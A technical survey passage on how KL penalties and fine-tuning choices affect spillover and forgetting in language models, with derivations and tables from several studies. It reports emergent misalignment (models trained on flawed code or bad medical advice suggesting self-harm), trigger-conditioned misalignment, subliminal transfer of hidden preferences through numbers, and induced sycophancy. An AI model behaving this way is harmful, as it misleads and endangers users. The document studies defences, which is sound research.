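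A small adapter is not selective. The fixed vector applies to every prompt, and it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 21.7 to 23.6 on ordinary Wikipedia text. Measuring KL at a single token could in principle detect a change in almost any of the vector's 1,024 numbers, since the read-out matrix connects them all to the token probabilities. A model with billions of trainable parameters has many more ways to change its behaviour on one kind of prompt while compensating on another. But as the two-parameter model shows, even this doesn't require many parameters if the measured prompts differ enough from the others.

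The size of a parameter update doesn't determine how much the model's behavior changes. DPO more than halved GPT-2 medium's toxicity, yet every parameter tensor still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, meaning that it pointed in almost the same direction. Many small shifts can add up if they all push the hidden vectors the same way. Conversely, an enormous update can have no effect, as when the weights into a ReLU unit are multiplied by a million and the weights out of it are divided by a million. Keeping the parameters close to their starting values therefore doesn't by itself prevent changes on other prompts. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove this for fine-tuning on a few examples in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*.

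## Does ordinary fine-tuning use that room?

A policy can match the base model on every measured prompt and still behave differently on others, but fine-tuning may never reach such a policy. It starts at the base model and follows gradients computed on its own examples, so it visits only a small part of the possible policies. The evidence suggests that it makes little use of directions that leave behaviour on the measured prompts unchanged. It still changes behaviour on other prompts, because the directions it does use affect those prompts too.

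### Where the gradients lead

The earlier two-parameter logistic model has logit $z = a x_1 + b x_2$, with $a=b=0$ in the base model. Suppose a developer trains it to answer "yes" at the input $(1,0)$ and measures KL at the same input. The gradient for $b$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is zero at this input, so $b$ stays at 0 even though changing it would not affect the measured KL. Training raises $a$ to 2.2, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and a KL of 0.368 nats.

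The probability at $(1,1)$ also rises to 0.9, since the logit there is $a+b$. This is spillover, a change on a prompt that was not in the fine-tuning data. Setting $b=-2.2$ would have prevented it without changing the measured KL, but nothing in the training data pushes $b$ in that direction, so fine-tuning leaves the free direction unused in this example.

The same reasoning applies to large models. Moving along a free direction does not change the probability of any output to the measured prompts, to first order, so every gradient on those prompts is perpendicular to that direction. So if a developer trains and measures on the same prompts, plain gradient descent does not at first move the model along any exact free direction.

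In practice, fine-tuning does move the parameters somewhat along the free directions, because those directions turn as the parameters change and because few developers use plain gradient descent. Most use a variant of Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. If the developer trains at $(1,0.1)$, the gradient for $b$ is always a tenth of the gradient for $a$. Plain gradient descent therefore moves $b$ a tenth as far, and when the probability at the trained input reaches 0.9, the probability at $(1,1)$ is 0.916. Adam removes the difference in scale and moves both parameters about equally. At the same point in training, the measured KL is still 0.368 nats, but the probability at $(1,1)$ is 0.982 and the KL there is 0.60 nats instead of 0.41.

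Training on prompts outside the measured distribution can also move the model in directions that don't affect the KL on the measured prompts. Training on one example at $(0,1)$ would change $b$ without adding to the KL at $(1,0)$.

### Why a local edit spreads

Awasthi and colleagues prove that some spillover is unavoidable under certain conditions. They consider a model fine-tuned on $m$ examples with squared loss. For each example, the derivatives of each number in the model's output with respect to the parameters form a vector. The linear combinations of all these vectors make up the tangent space of the fine-tuning examples.

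Let $J$ be the matrix with these vectors as its rows, and let $J_x$ contain the same derivatives at an evaluation input $x$. For squared loss, the matrix $K=\mathbb{E}_x[J_x^\top J_x]$ has the role that the Fisher matrix has for KL: a small parameter change $\Delta$ produces a mean squared change of $\Delta^\top K\Delta$ in the evaluation outputs. The tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ is given by

$$\gamma^2=\min_{v\neq 0}\frac{v^\top K v}{\|v\|^2},$$

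where $v$ ranges over the tangent space. If $\gamma$ is above zero, every parameter change within the tangent space alters the evaluation outputs somewhere.

The proof is short when the output is linear in the parameters. Let $r$ be the vector of differences between the new labels and the base model's outputs on the $m$ examples. To fit the examples, the update must satisfy $J\Delta=r$. Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the rows of $J$, so $\Delta$ lies in the tangent space. The matrix $J$ can lengthen a vector by at most a factor $\sigma$, its largest singular value, so $\|\Delta\|\ge\|r\|/\sigma$. The spillover, defined as half the mean squared change on the evaluation inputs, is then

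$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top K\Delta\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\gamma^2\|\Delta\|^2\;\ge\;\tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

For nonlinear models the bound has the same form with a smaller constant, but it needs more assumptions. The derivatives must change slowly near the starting parameters, the examples' derivative vectors must be clearly independent of one another, and the edit must be small. The limit on the edit's size depends on $\gamma$, so when the overlap is slight, the theorem covers only very small edits. Under these assumptions the update stays close to the tangent space, and the model's curvature is too weak to cancel the spillover.

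A KL constraint on the fine-tuning prompts limits how far the model's outputs on those prompts can move, which limits $\|r\|$. This lowers the guaranteed spillover, but only because the model learns less.

Limiting parameter movement has the same drawback. In the linear case, gradient descent already finds the shortest update that fits the examples, so a penalty on movement can shorten that update only by making it fit the examples less well. An update that avoids spillover has to be longer. In the logistic model, adding $b=-2.2$ to cancel the change at $(1,1)$ lengthens the update from 2.2 to 3.1.

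Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on small synthetic problems. They drew inputs from two populations, A and B, each concentrated near a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and varied how many of the six dimensions the populations shared. After training a model on 5,000 examples from both, they fine-tuned it on a few examples from A with shifted labels and measured the spillover, meaning the change on B. With 32 examples, the spillover in a linear model averaged 0.0026 when the subspaces shared no dimensions and 0.1555 when they were identical. In a network with one attention layer, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. A penalty that pulled the parameters towards their starting values substantially reduced movement, but spillover stayed large when the overlap was large.

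In another experiment, the researchers gave the two populations the same mean and scaled up the variance of B. Spillover grew as the inputs from B moved further from the fine-tuning examples. This refutes the idea that distant inputs are safe, but the result is almost guaranteed for the linear model, because a fixed parameter change has a larger effect on larger inputs.

It is unclear how much the bound matters for language models. They normally train on cross-entropy rather than squared loss, and the researchers call for tests on real language models. The overlap is also a minimum over every direction in the tangent space, so the bound weakens as examples are added. A single reply of 2,000 tokens supplies at least 2,000 output values to fit, and the least sensitive of those directions may have almost no effect on other prompts. The minimum spillover guaranteed by the theorem would then be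 close to zero, even if the typical spillover were large.

### KL on the new task predicts forgetting

If spillover comes mainly from directions that also change the measured outputs, a developer should be able to infer something about changes elsewhere from the measured KL. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found such a relationship when they compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction-following and coding, and the robot model's on opening and closing drawers.

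The RL runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new-task and old-task performance. As RL improved the new skill, performance on the old tasks hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task but lowered performance on the old tasks much more, especially after training on mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

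Across methods, forgetting rose with the forward KL on the new task's prompts. In the language-model experiments, a quadratic function of this KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

They also built a toy version that allowed about 500 training runs per method. They first trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on only the digits, counting any label with the right parity as correct, so a picture of a 4 could receive any even label. They measured forgetting on the clothing images and tried to predict it from various measures of change.

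| Measure of change | Share of variance in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the digits | 96% |
| Reverse KL on the digits | 93% |
| Total variation on the digits | 80% |
| Parameter change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 58% |
| Parameter change, spectral norm | 58% |
| Change in hidden activations | 52–55% |
| Parameter change, sum of absolute values | 34% |

The Fisher-weighted measure did surprisingly badly, given that the researchers computed its weights on the old task's inputs. The parameter changes may have been too large for the second-order formula to be accurate, or weighting each parameter separately may have missed important combinations of parameters.

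In the toy task, two policies that are always right can have very different KLs. Suppose the starting network gave all ten labels a probability of 0.1. On an even digit, a policy that spread its answers evenly over the five even labels would have a reverse KL of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while one that always answered "0" would have a KL of $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. SFT teaches the network whichever labels the developer supplies, whereas RL strengthens correct answers that the network already gives.

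Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by calculating, for each image, the fully correct labels closest to the starting network's predictions. SFT on those labels forgot less than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. In the toy task, the answers the network learned mattered more than the training algorithm.

A further comparison on the chemistry questions separated two features of RL, learning from the current policy's own outputs (on-policy training) and lowering the probability of wrong answers. An on-policy method that only reinforced correct answers behaved much like standard RL. A method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT. The low KL therefore appears to come from on-policy sampling.

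Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1, policy-gradient RL converges to whichever fully successful policy has the smallest reverse KL from its starting point. They acknowledge that the proof assumes a family of policies with a simple geometric structure that neural networks generally lack.

### A pattern among trained models is not a bound

These results don't rule out free directions, because they describe where particular training methods ended up. No one was searching for policies with low KL on the new task and heavy forgetting elsewhere.

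In the logistic model, suppose a developer runs plain gradient descent at $(1,0)$ many times and stops at different points. The KL at $(1,1)$ equals the KL at $(1,0)$ in each run, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. But $b$ is still free, and a policy with $b=5$ would lie far from the line. The two KLs correlate strongly across these runs because every run moved in the same direction.

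A developer can therefore treat a high KL on the new task as a warning that other behaviour may have changed, but a low KL doesn't rule this out when the reward is unusual or the data mixture is different. Shenfeld and colleagues also say that they have no mechanistic explanation for why a larger KL on the new task disrupts old knowledge, and that they don't know whether the relationship holds for frontier models.

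Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive an actual bound, but for a different KL. Let $\bar K$ be the forward per-token KL on the old task's prompts, taken along outputs from the old policy. If outputs have at most $H$ tokens and rewards vary by at most $B$, then

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}| \le B\sqrt{H\bar K/2}.$$

For 1,000-token outputs and a reward between 0 and 1, a per-token KL of 0.00002 nats limits the change in expected reward to 0.1. The inequality does not include the KL on the new task.

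### Replications and exceptions

The finding that RL forgets less than SFT has held up better than the relationship between forgetting and KL. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions with SFT raised its score on that task by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. RL raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. When the model was trained on an arithmetic puzzle, SFT gained 25.5 points and lost 36.4 on other tasks, while RL gained 60.4 and again had no loss.

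They also ran RL with and without a KL penalty. The trade-off was similar either way, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions, so the penalty was not what preserved old abilities in most of these runs. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they credit on-policy data. Models trained with SFT also forgot little or nothing if they generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

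But the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52. When Llama 3.2 1B learned the general-knowledge task from its own filtered answers, its KL was 39.3 and its average on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. When it learned from a larger model's answers, its KL was higher, at 48.4, but its average fell less, by 28.9 points. Differences between tasks were even greater. RL on the arithmetic puzzle produced a KL of 70.6 with no forgetting. Answers to different tasks differ in length and variety, so a threshold that works for one task may be useless for another.

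The relationship was weaker still when models were trained on documents. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, used synthetic news and biomedical texts. Correlations between per-token KL on the training material and forgetting ranged from +0.54 to −0.55, depending on the model, the documents and the benchmark. Each correlation is based on only a handful of training methods, so the negative values may be noise. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on KL to predict forgetting in this setting.

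Adding a KL penalty to SFT gave equally uneven results. Ordinary fine-tuning on the synthetic news lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's score on hard mathematics problems from 37.2% to 23.9%, but with the penalty the score fell only to 36.2%. On the same documents, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score from 85.3% to 68.1%, and with the penalty it fell further, to 64.9%.

The models deteriorated most at the skills that instruction tuning and later training had improved most, such as following instructions, mathematics and coding. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour. News articles resemble pretraining text, so the gradients from them may push the parameters back along directions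 that the later training had used.

Luo and colleagues found that RL can also cause substantial forgetting. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the models initially performed poorly, because several earlier studies had used tasks that the models might have seen in pretraining. Both RL and SFT caused severe forgetting. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts didn't reduce the forgetting and made the models learn less.

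Chen and colleagues had seen a similar limit in a simulation with one-dimensional distributions, where RL began to cause forgetting once the new target was far enough from anything the policy already did. Tests on familiar tasks may therefore have understated how much forgetting RL can cause.

Luo and colleagues reduced forgetting by penalising movement only in the parameters that had moved most during earlier tasks. Their penalty restricts which parameters move as well as how far they move, so its success is consistent with the failure of the general movement penalty in the spillover experiments.

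Another exception favours RL. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model retained more of its earlier ability than the SFT model, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original. It also preserved more of the internal components that had carried out the old task. Shenfeld and colleagues had found a similar difference in internal geometry on Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to their training tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original model, their RL models scored 0.94 and their SFT models 0.56. A model's outputs can apparently change a good deal on the new task while the computation behind other tasks changes little.

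### Longer pretraining makes models more sensitive

The same parameter update can cause more spillover in one model than in another. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. They pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on that text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. When the changes to the weights were large enough, the extra damage eventually outweighed the benefit of longer pretraining.

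They saw a similar effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with public checkpoints. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The comparison is complicated because the checkpoints came from a single run and had different learning rates when pretraining stopped, but the experiments with small models removed this problem. They did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

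Random noise moves the parameters a little in every direction, so its effect depends roughly on the average curvature. The results suggest that this average rises during pretraining, but the flattest directions could still be as flat as before. A policy that deliberately exploits those directions is affected by their curvature rather than the average.

The finding is another reason to distrust limits on parameter movement. A learning rate or parameter distance that was safe for one model may do more damage to a successor trained on more text. If the successor's sensitivity to parameter changes rose as much on the measured prompts as on other text, a KL budget would compensate by allowing a smaller update. If sensitivity rose mainly on other text, the same measured KL would allow more spillover onto that text.

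### When unrelated data carry a behaviour

In the studies above, fine-tuning on one task disturbed others. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can also transmit a specific preference through apparently meaningless data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a teacher model that is obsessed with cats and generates sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers can become obsessed with cats too.

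Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same parameters as the teacher. A simple version uses squared loss. Suppose the teacher made one small gradient step $\Delta_T$ that reduced some loss, such as the loss on prompts about cats. The student, still at the starting point, now imitates the teacher on unrelated inputs whose output derivatives form the matrix $J$. To first order, the teacher's outputs there differ from the student's by $J\Delta_T$, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by

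$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student can't move away from the teacher. Since $\Delta_T$ is a descent direction for the teacher's original loss, the student's step also reduces that loss, even though the student never saw the relevant prompts. The only exception is when $J\Delta_T=0$, meaning the teacher's update doesn't change its outputs on the unrelated inputs to first order.

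A KL penalty works similarly, with the base model as the teacher. If the policy has moved by $d$ from the base model, a small gradient step on the penalty changes the parameters by about $-\eta Fd$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix on the measured prompts. This step brings the parameters closer to the base model unless $d$ is a free direction. So a penalty on a narrow set of prompts can undo changes on many other prompts, if the parameter changes that cause them also affect the measured outputs at least slightly. This may partly explain why constraints on limited data work better in practice than the worst case suggests.

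A fine-tuned model can move closer to the base model in parameters but further from it in behaviour on some prompts. Suppose the logistic model has reached $a=2$ and $b=-2$, so it matches the base model at $(1,1)$. A KL penalty measured only at $(1,0)$ pulls $a$ back towards zero and leaves $b$ unchanged. The parameters end up closer to the base model's, but the probability of "yes" at $(1,1)$ falls from 0.5 towards 0.12. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the loss that the teacher's own step reduced.

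Recent papers disagree on how robust subliminal learning is in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that transmission was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when training could change all the parameters. It also found that a student trained with a standard system prompt did not show the trait when tested without one. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share an initialisation, because otherwise they would not connect the same statistical patterns to the same internal biases.

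*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts that requirement. Using versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, it found that preferences transferred between models with different initial weights and a different order of pretraining data. They also transferred in both directions between models of 160 and 410 million parameters, which can't share initial weights because their layers differ in size. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, so something else must contribute, perhaps structure that models learn from similar pretraining text.

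The dispute over initialisation doesn't affect a KL penalty, because the policy starts from the base model's parameters. The result for full fine-tuning is more worrying for a developer who hopes that a penalty on a narrow set of prompts will also preserve behaviour on other prompts. If training on a teacher's number sequences doesn't measurably shift a student towards the teacher's preferences when all the parameters can change, a penalty on a similarly narrow set of prompts may do little to keep the policy close to the base model on other prompts.

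## Does it matter which prompts the constraint is applied to?

Because of spillover, a developer has to decide which prompts to apply a KL penalty to. The fine-tuning prompts are convenient because the training code already runs the policy on them. The alternative is a separate set of prompts that represents the behaviour worth keeping. Research on emergent misalignment, an unusually severe kind of spillover, provides the best evidence on this choice.

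### Emergent misalignment as a test case

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models learned to do this, but also started giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give the example of a model suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate of such answers at roughly 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Later work produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice and even on unpopular aesthetic preferences.

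Emergent misalignment makes a good test because the damage appears on different prompts from the training data, and researchers can measure the model's behaviour on both. An ideal constraint would let the model learn the narrow behaviour without changing anything else. In these experiments, bad medical advice stands in for any unusual behaviour that a customer might want to teach.

The logistic model with $z = a x_1 + b x_2$, starting from $a=b=0$, shows why the choice of prompts could matter. Let $(1,1)$ be the task prompt and $(1,0)$ represent all other prompts. Training the model by gradient descent to answer "yes" at the task prompt raises $a$ and $b$ equally. When the probability of "yes" reaches 0.9 there, both parameters are 1.1, and the probability of "yes" on other prompts has risen from 0.5 to 0.75.

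A KL penalty at $(1,1)$ also affects both parameters equally, so it can't reduce the spillover without reducing the learning too. Lowering the other prompts to 0.55 would mean lowering the task prompt to 0.60. A strong penalty at $(1,0)$ keeps $a$ near zero without affecting $b$, so training can raise $b$ to 2.2, which gives 0.9 on the task prompt and 0.5 on the others.

### A penalty on the task data

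Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the task data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security, using 5,400 examples from each. At every token of a training answer, the penalty compared the next-token distribution of the model being trained with the original model's. The training loss therefore pushed the model towards the harmful answer at the same tokens where the penalty pulled it back towards the original model.

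Broad misalignment was measured with 24 open-ended questions (eight questions, each in three formats), and narrow misalignment with held-out questions from the training domain. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score above 50.

A penalty weight of 0.1 reduced broad misalignment from 25.29% to 2.21% in the model trained on legal advice and from 19.75% to 1.58% in the model trained on medical advice, a drop of more than 90% in both cases. It also reduced the narrow misalignment that the data taught, from 22.73% to 8.73% for legal advice and from 51.73% to 35.77% for medical advice. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

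The researchers also varied the weight. All figures are percentages of answers.

| Penalty weight | Code, broad | Code, narrow | Legal, broad | Legal, narrow | Medical, broad | Medical, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 51.60 | 25.29 | 22.73 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 52.50 | 23.50 | 22.10 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 50.23 | 18.38 | 19.57 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 25.69 | 2.96 | 9.20 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
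| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.46 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

Each score comes from a single run. The legal figures at a weight of 0.1 differ slightly from those in the main comparison (2.96% against 2.21% for broad misalignment), which gives some idea of the noise.

The trade-off is milder than in the logistic model, where the two behaviours rise and fall together. A weight of 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment caused by the code data and about half of that caused by the medical data, while barely weakening the narrow behaviour. This may be partly because a modest shift back towards the original model can lift many borderline answers above the threshold of 30. With the legal data, no weight in the table kept broad misalignment low while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour well.

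*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a similar difference between domains when it tested early stopping, which ends training before misalignment appears. It worked for code, which is far from the questions used to test alignment. With medical data, misalignment appeared early and couldn't be separated from learning the task.

A penalty on the task data can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic with redefined operators. In one version, plus and times swap meanings, so $4+2$ equals 8. Plain fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of the problems, depending on which operators had changed. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0% to 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did no harm when the operators kept their usual meanings.

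The KL penalty also did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Exact-match accuracy was 0% for the original model, 41.60% after plain fine-tuning, and 44.55% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The arithmetic task may differ because the original model was more confident in its old answers. The model is nearly certain that $4+2$ is 6, so switching to 8 requires a large KL divergence. The Faroese answers are phrases from a passage in the prompt, so the original model may already have given the right words a reasonable probability. Kaczér and colleagues say it is an open question how often real tasks resemble the arithmetic one.

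The penalty also slowed learning in RL on school mathematics. Averaged over three runs, a 3-billion-parameter model went from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1. With a weight of 1.0, it fell to 61.3%.

### Adding safe examples instead

Kaczér and colleagues compared the penalty with a method that acts on separate prompts, which they call interleaving. They mixed harmless questions and good answers from a general instruction-following dataset into the fine-tuning data, adding 5% to its size. In an improved version they chose the added examples with the help of several deliberately misaligned models. Let $L_{\text{mis}}$ be the average loss per token of those models on an example and $L_{\text{al}}$ the loss of the aligned model. The example's score is

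$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps examples with an unusually low $L_{\text{al}}$ from dominating the ranking. A high score means that misaligned models find the good answer much less likely than the aligned model does. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers filtered those out.

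| Method | Legal, broad | Legal, narrow | Medical, broad | Medical, narrow | Redefined arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 | 30–38 |
| KL penalty on task data | 2.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0–1 |
| 5% random safe examples | 2.3 | 21.2 | 4.4 | 52.0 | 29–38 |
| 5% selected safe examples | 0.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 | 33–38 |

For these datasets, the selected examples prevented broad misalignment at least as well as the penalty did, and left the narrow behaviour almost intact. They also worked for code, even though none of the misaligned models used in the selection had trained on code. This matches the logistic model, in which intervening on other prompts blocks the spillover without affecting the task.

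The result is less consistent in the 32-billion-parameter model. Adding 5% selected examples left broad misalignment at 7.9% after medical training, compared with 11.3% for random examples, but selected examples did slightly worse than random ones after legal and security training. With 50% added, selected examples did better in all four domains. The KL penalty also kept answers more coherent than interleaving did. In the smaller model, 2.3% of general answers were incoherent after legal training with the penalty, compared with 15.0% with selected examples.

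### A penalty on separate data

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues applied the KL penalty to prompts separate from the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect the rest of its behaviour. They deliberately chose a small, imperfect set because developers won't have examples of every situation in which a model might go wrong.

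Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved it, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a much better trade-off, and only direct preference optimisation, using pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, was comparable. Some trade-off remained with every method, though longer training with the KL penalty reduced it further.

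Mixing teaches the model to write the particular answers in the 300 examples, so it can learn their wording and style and still give harmful answers elsewhere. Some of the answers were also poor, because they came from a preference dataset in which the "preferred" answer only has to be better than the alternative. The KL penalty uses the answers' text only as places to compare the policy with the original model, so a mediocre answer can still be useful.

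The second experiment had no harmful training data. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on greatest common divisor problems. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked for confirmation. Every proposed answer was correct, so the training examples never showed the model disagreeing with the user. The model got better at this kind of mathematics, including remainder problems, which were not in the training data. It also became sycophantic, confirming wrong claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine even when it gave the right answer if asked directly.

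To counter this, the researchers used examples of an assistant correcting wrong claims about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples looked promising, as did a penalty on changes to the model's internal activations. The best trade-off came from removing the part of each task update that lay along the gradient of the alignment data. The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals were wide even with six runs per method.

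Neither study compared the two placements of the KL penalty. The studies also used different models and scoring cutoffs. Azarbal and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 80, while the other study used 30. The evidence for using separate prompts is therefore indirect, and comes from the interleaving results and the explanation based on the logistic model.

A developer can also apply the constraint to questions similar to the training questions, changing only the system prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao and colleagues trained a behaviour under one system prompt and applied a forward KL penalty under a different reference prompt. Across two models and two tasks, the behaviour appeared in 61% to 87% of answers under the training prompt and in 4.5% to 24.5% under other prompts. So the penalty limited the behaviour to the training prompt fairly well without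 preventing the model from learning it.

### How close must the prompts be?

In the sycophancy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues found that only alignment examples about greatest common divisors reduced sycophancy on new questions about greatest common divisors, while examples from more distant subjects didn't. They say, from experience rather than formal measurement, that how close the alignment examples are in meaning to the prompts they are meant to protect helps predict whether the method works.

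The researchers studied this further in a toy task, in which they taught the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 a rule that assigns a colour to each pair of a point and a trigger word. The words came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. The model learned the rule perfectly, including for new words. The researchers then fine-tuned it on nine positive-emotion words with changed colours. It learned the new colours, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Random guesses would sometimes have been right, so the model had probably started applying the new rule to every category.

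Next, they added a single word from another category, with its original colours and 20 points. The model learned the right colours for that word but still got other words in the same category wrong. For example, if they added "pizza", the model could still get "burgers" wrong.

Five words from one category improved accuracy throughout that category and, in most cases, in others too. But five words from negative emotions, the category most like the one the researchers had changed, improved accuracy there only slowly and rarely helped elsewhere. Accuracy was easiest to restore on random strings, where one string recovered much of the lost accuracy on others.

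Behaviour close to the fine-tuning task is therefore the hardest to protect. The model has to draw a boundary between the two, and a few distant examples don't show it where the boundary is. (All of these toy runs used mixing, so a KL penalty on the same words might have done better.)

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, some of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, whatever the share of harmful recipes. But when a question mentioned fish or the sea, they sometimes gave misaligned answers, and did so more often as the share of harmful recipes rose. A developer who applied a penalty only to general questions, and tested the model only on those, could easily miss this. The constraint set needs to include prompts that resemble the training task but aren't part of it, such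 as harmless questions about fish.

### Is the penalty just more training data?

A reader of *Selective Generalization* questioned whether the KL penalty and mixing should differ so much. The reader argued that if the added answers come from the original model, a KL penalty on them amounts to increasing their share of the training data.

For forward KL, the argument is exactly right on average. For one prompt,

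$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[-\ln \pi(y\mid x)\big] - H(\pi_0).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on answers sampled from the original model. The second, $H(\pi_0)$, is the entropy of the original model's answers and doesn't depend on the policy. So minimising forward KL leads to the same policy as training on unlimited answers from the original model.

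Training on answers sampled from the original model and applying a KL penalty have different effects when there are few examples. Suppose the original model answers "yes" with probability 0.7, and the one sampled answer is "yes". Training on that sample pushes the probability towards 1. The KL penalty discourages this because it uses the probabilities of both "yes" and "no", and a policy that answered "yes" 99% of the time would have a forward KL of 0.78 nats. With only 300 examples and repeated passes, the difference between the two methods could be large.

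Azarbal and colleagues replied that the gap probably arose because their 300 answers had not come from the original model, and that repeating the experiment with the model's own answers would be valuable. Kaczér and colleagues ran a similar test. They had the original model write new answers to the prompts from their general dataset, and interleaved those. The table gives broad misalignment with 5% added data, and the average share of incoherent answers across the four domains.

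| Model | Source of added answers | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Existing dataset | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 | 18.5 |
| 7B | Original model | 0.79 | 2.54 | 4.50 | 1.63 | 12.9 |
| 32B | Existing dataset | 0.83 | 3.21 | 11.33 | 5.26 | 7.4 |
| 32B | Original model | 0.00 | 3.75 | 11.38 | 5.33 | 1.8 |

(These come from the paper's runs at different doses. For the 7B model, the on-policy figures in its main comparison match the runs with 20% added data rather than the stated 5%.)

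The original model's own answers kept the policy more coherent, as expected of an approximate KL penalty, but made little difference to broad misalignment. If the source of the answers fully explained the gap that Azarbal and colleagues saw, the dataset's answers should have done much worse here. Azarbal and colleagues used only 300 poor-quality examples, which seems at least as important. They also found that mixing worked better with a more diverse safety dataset.

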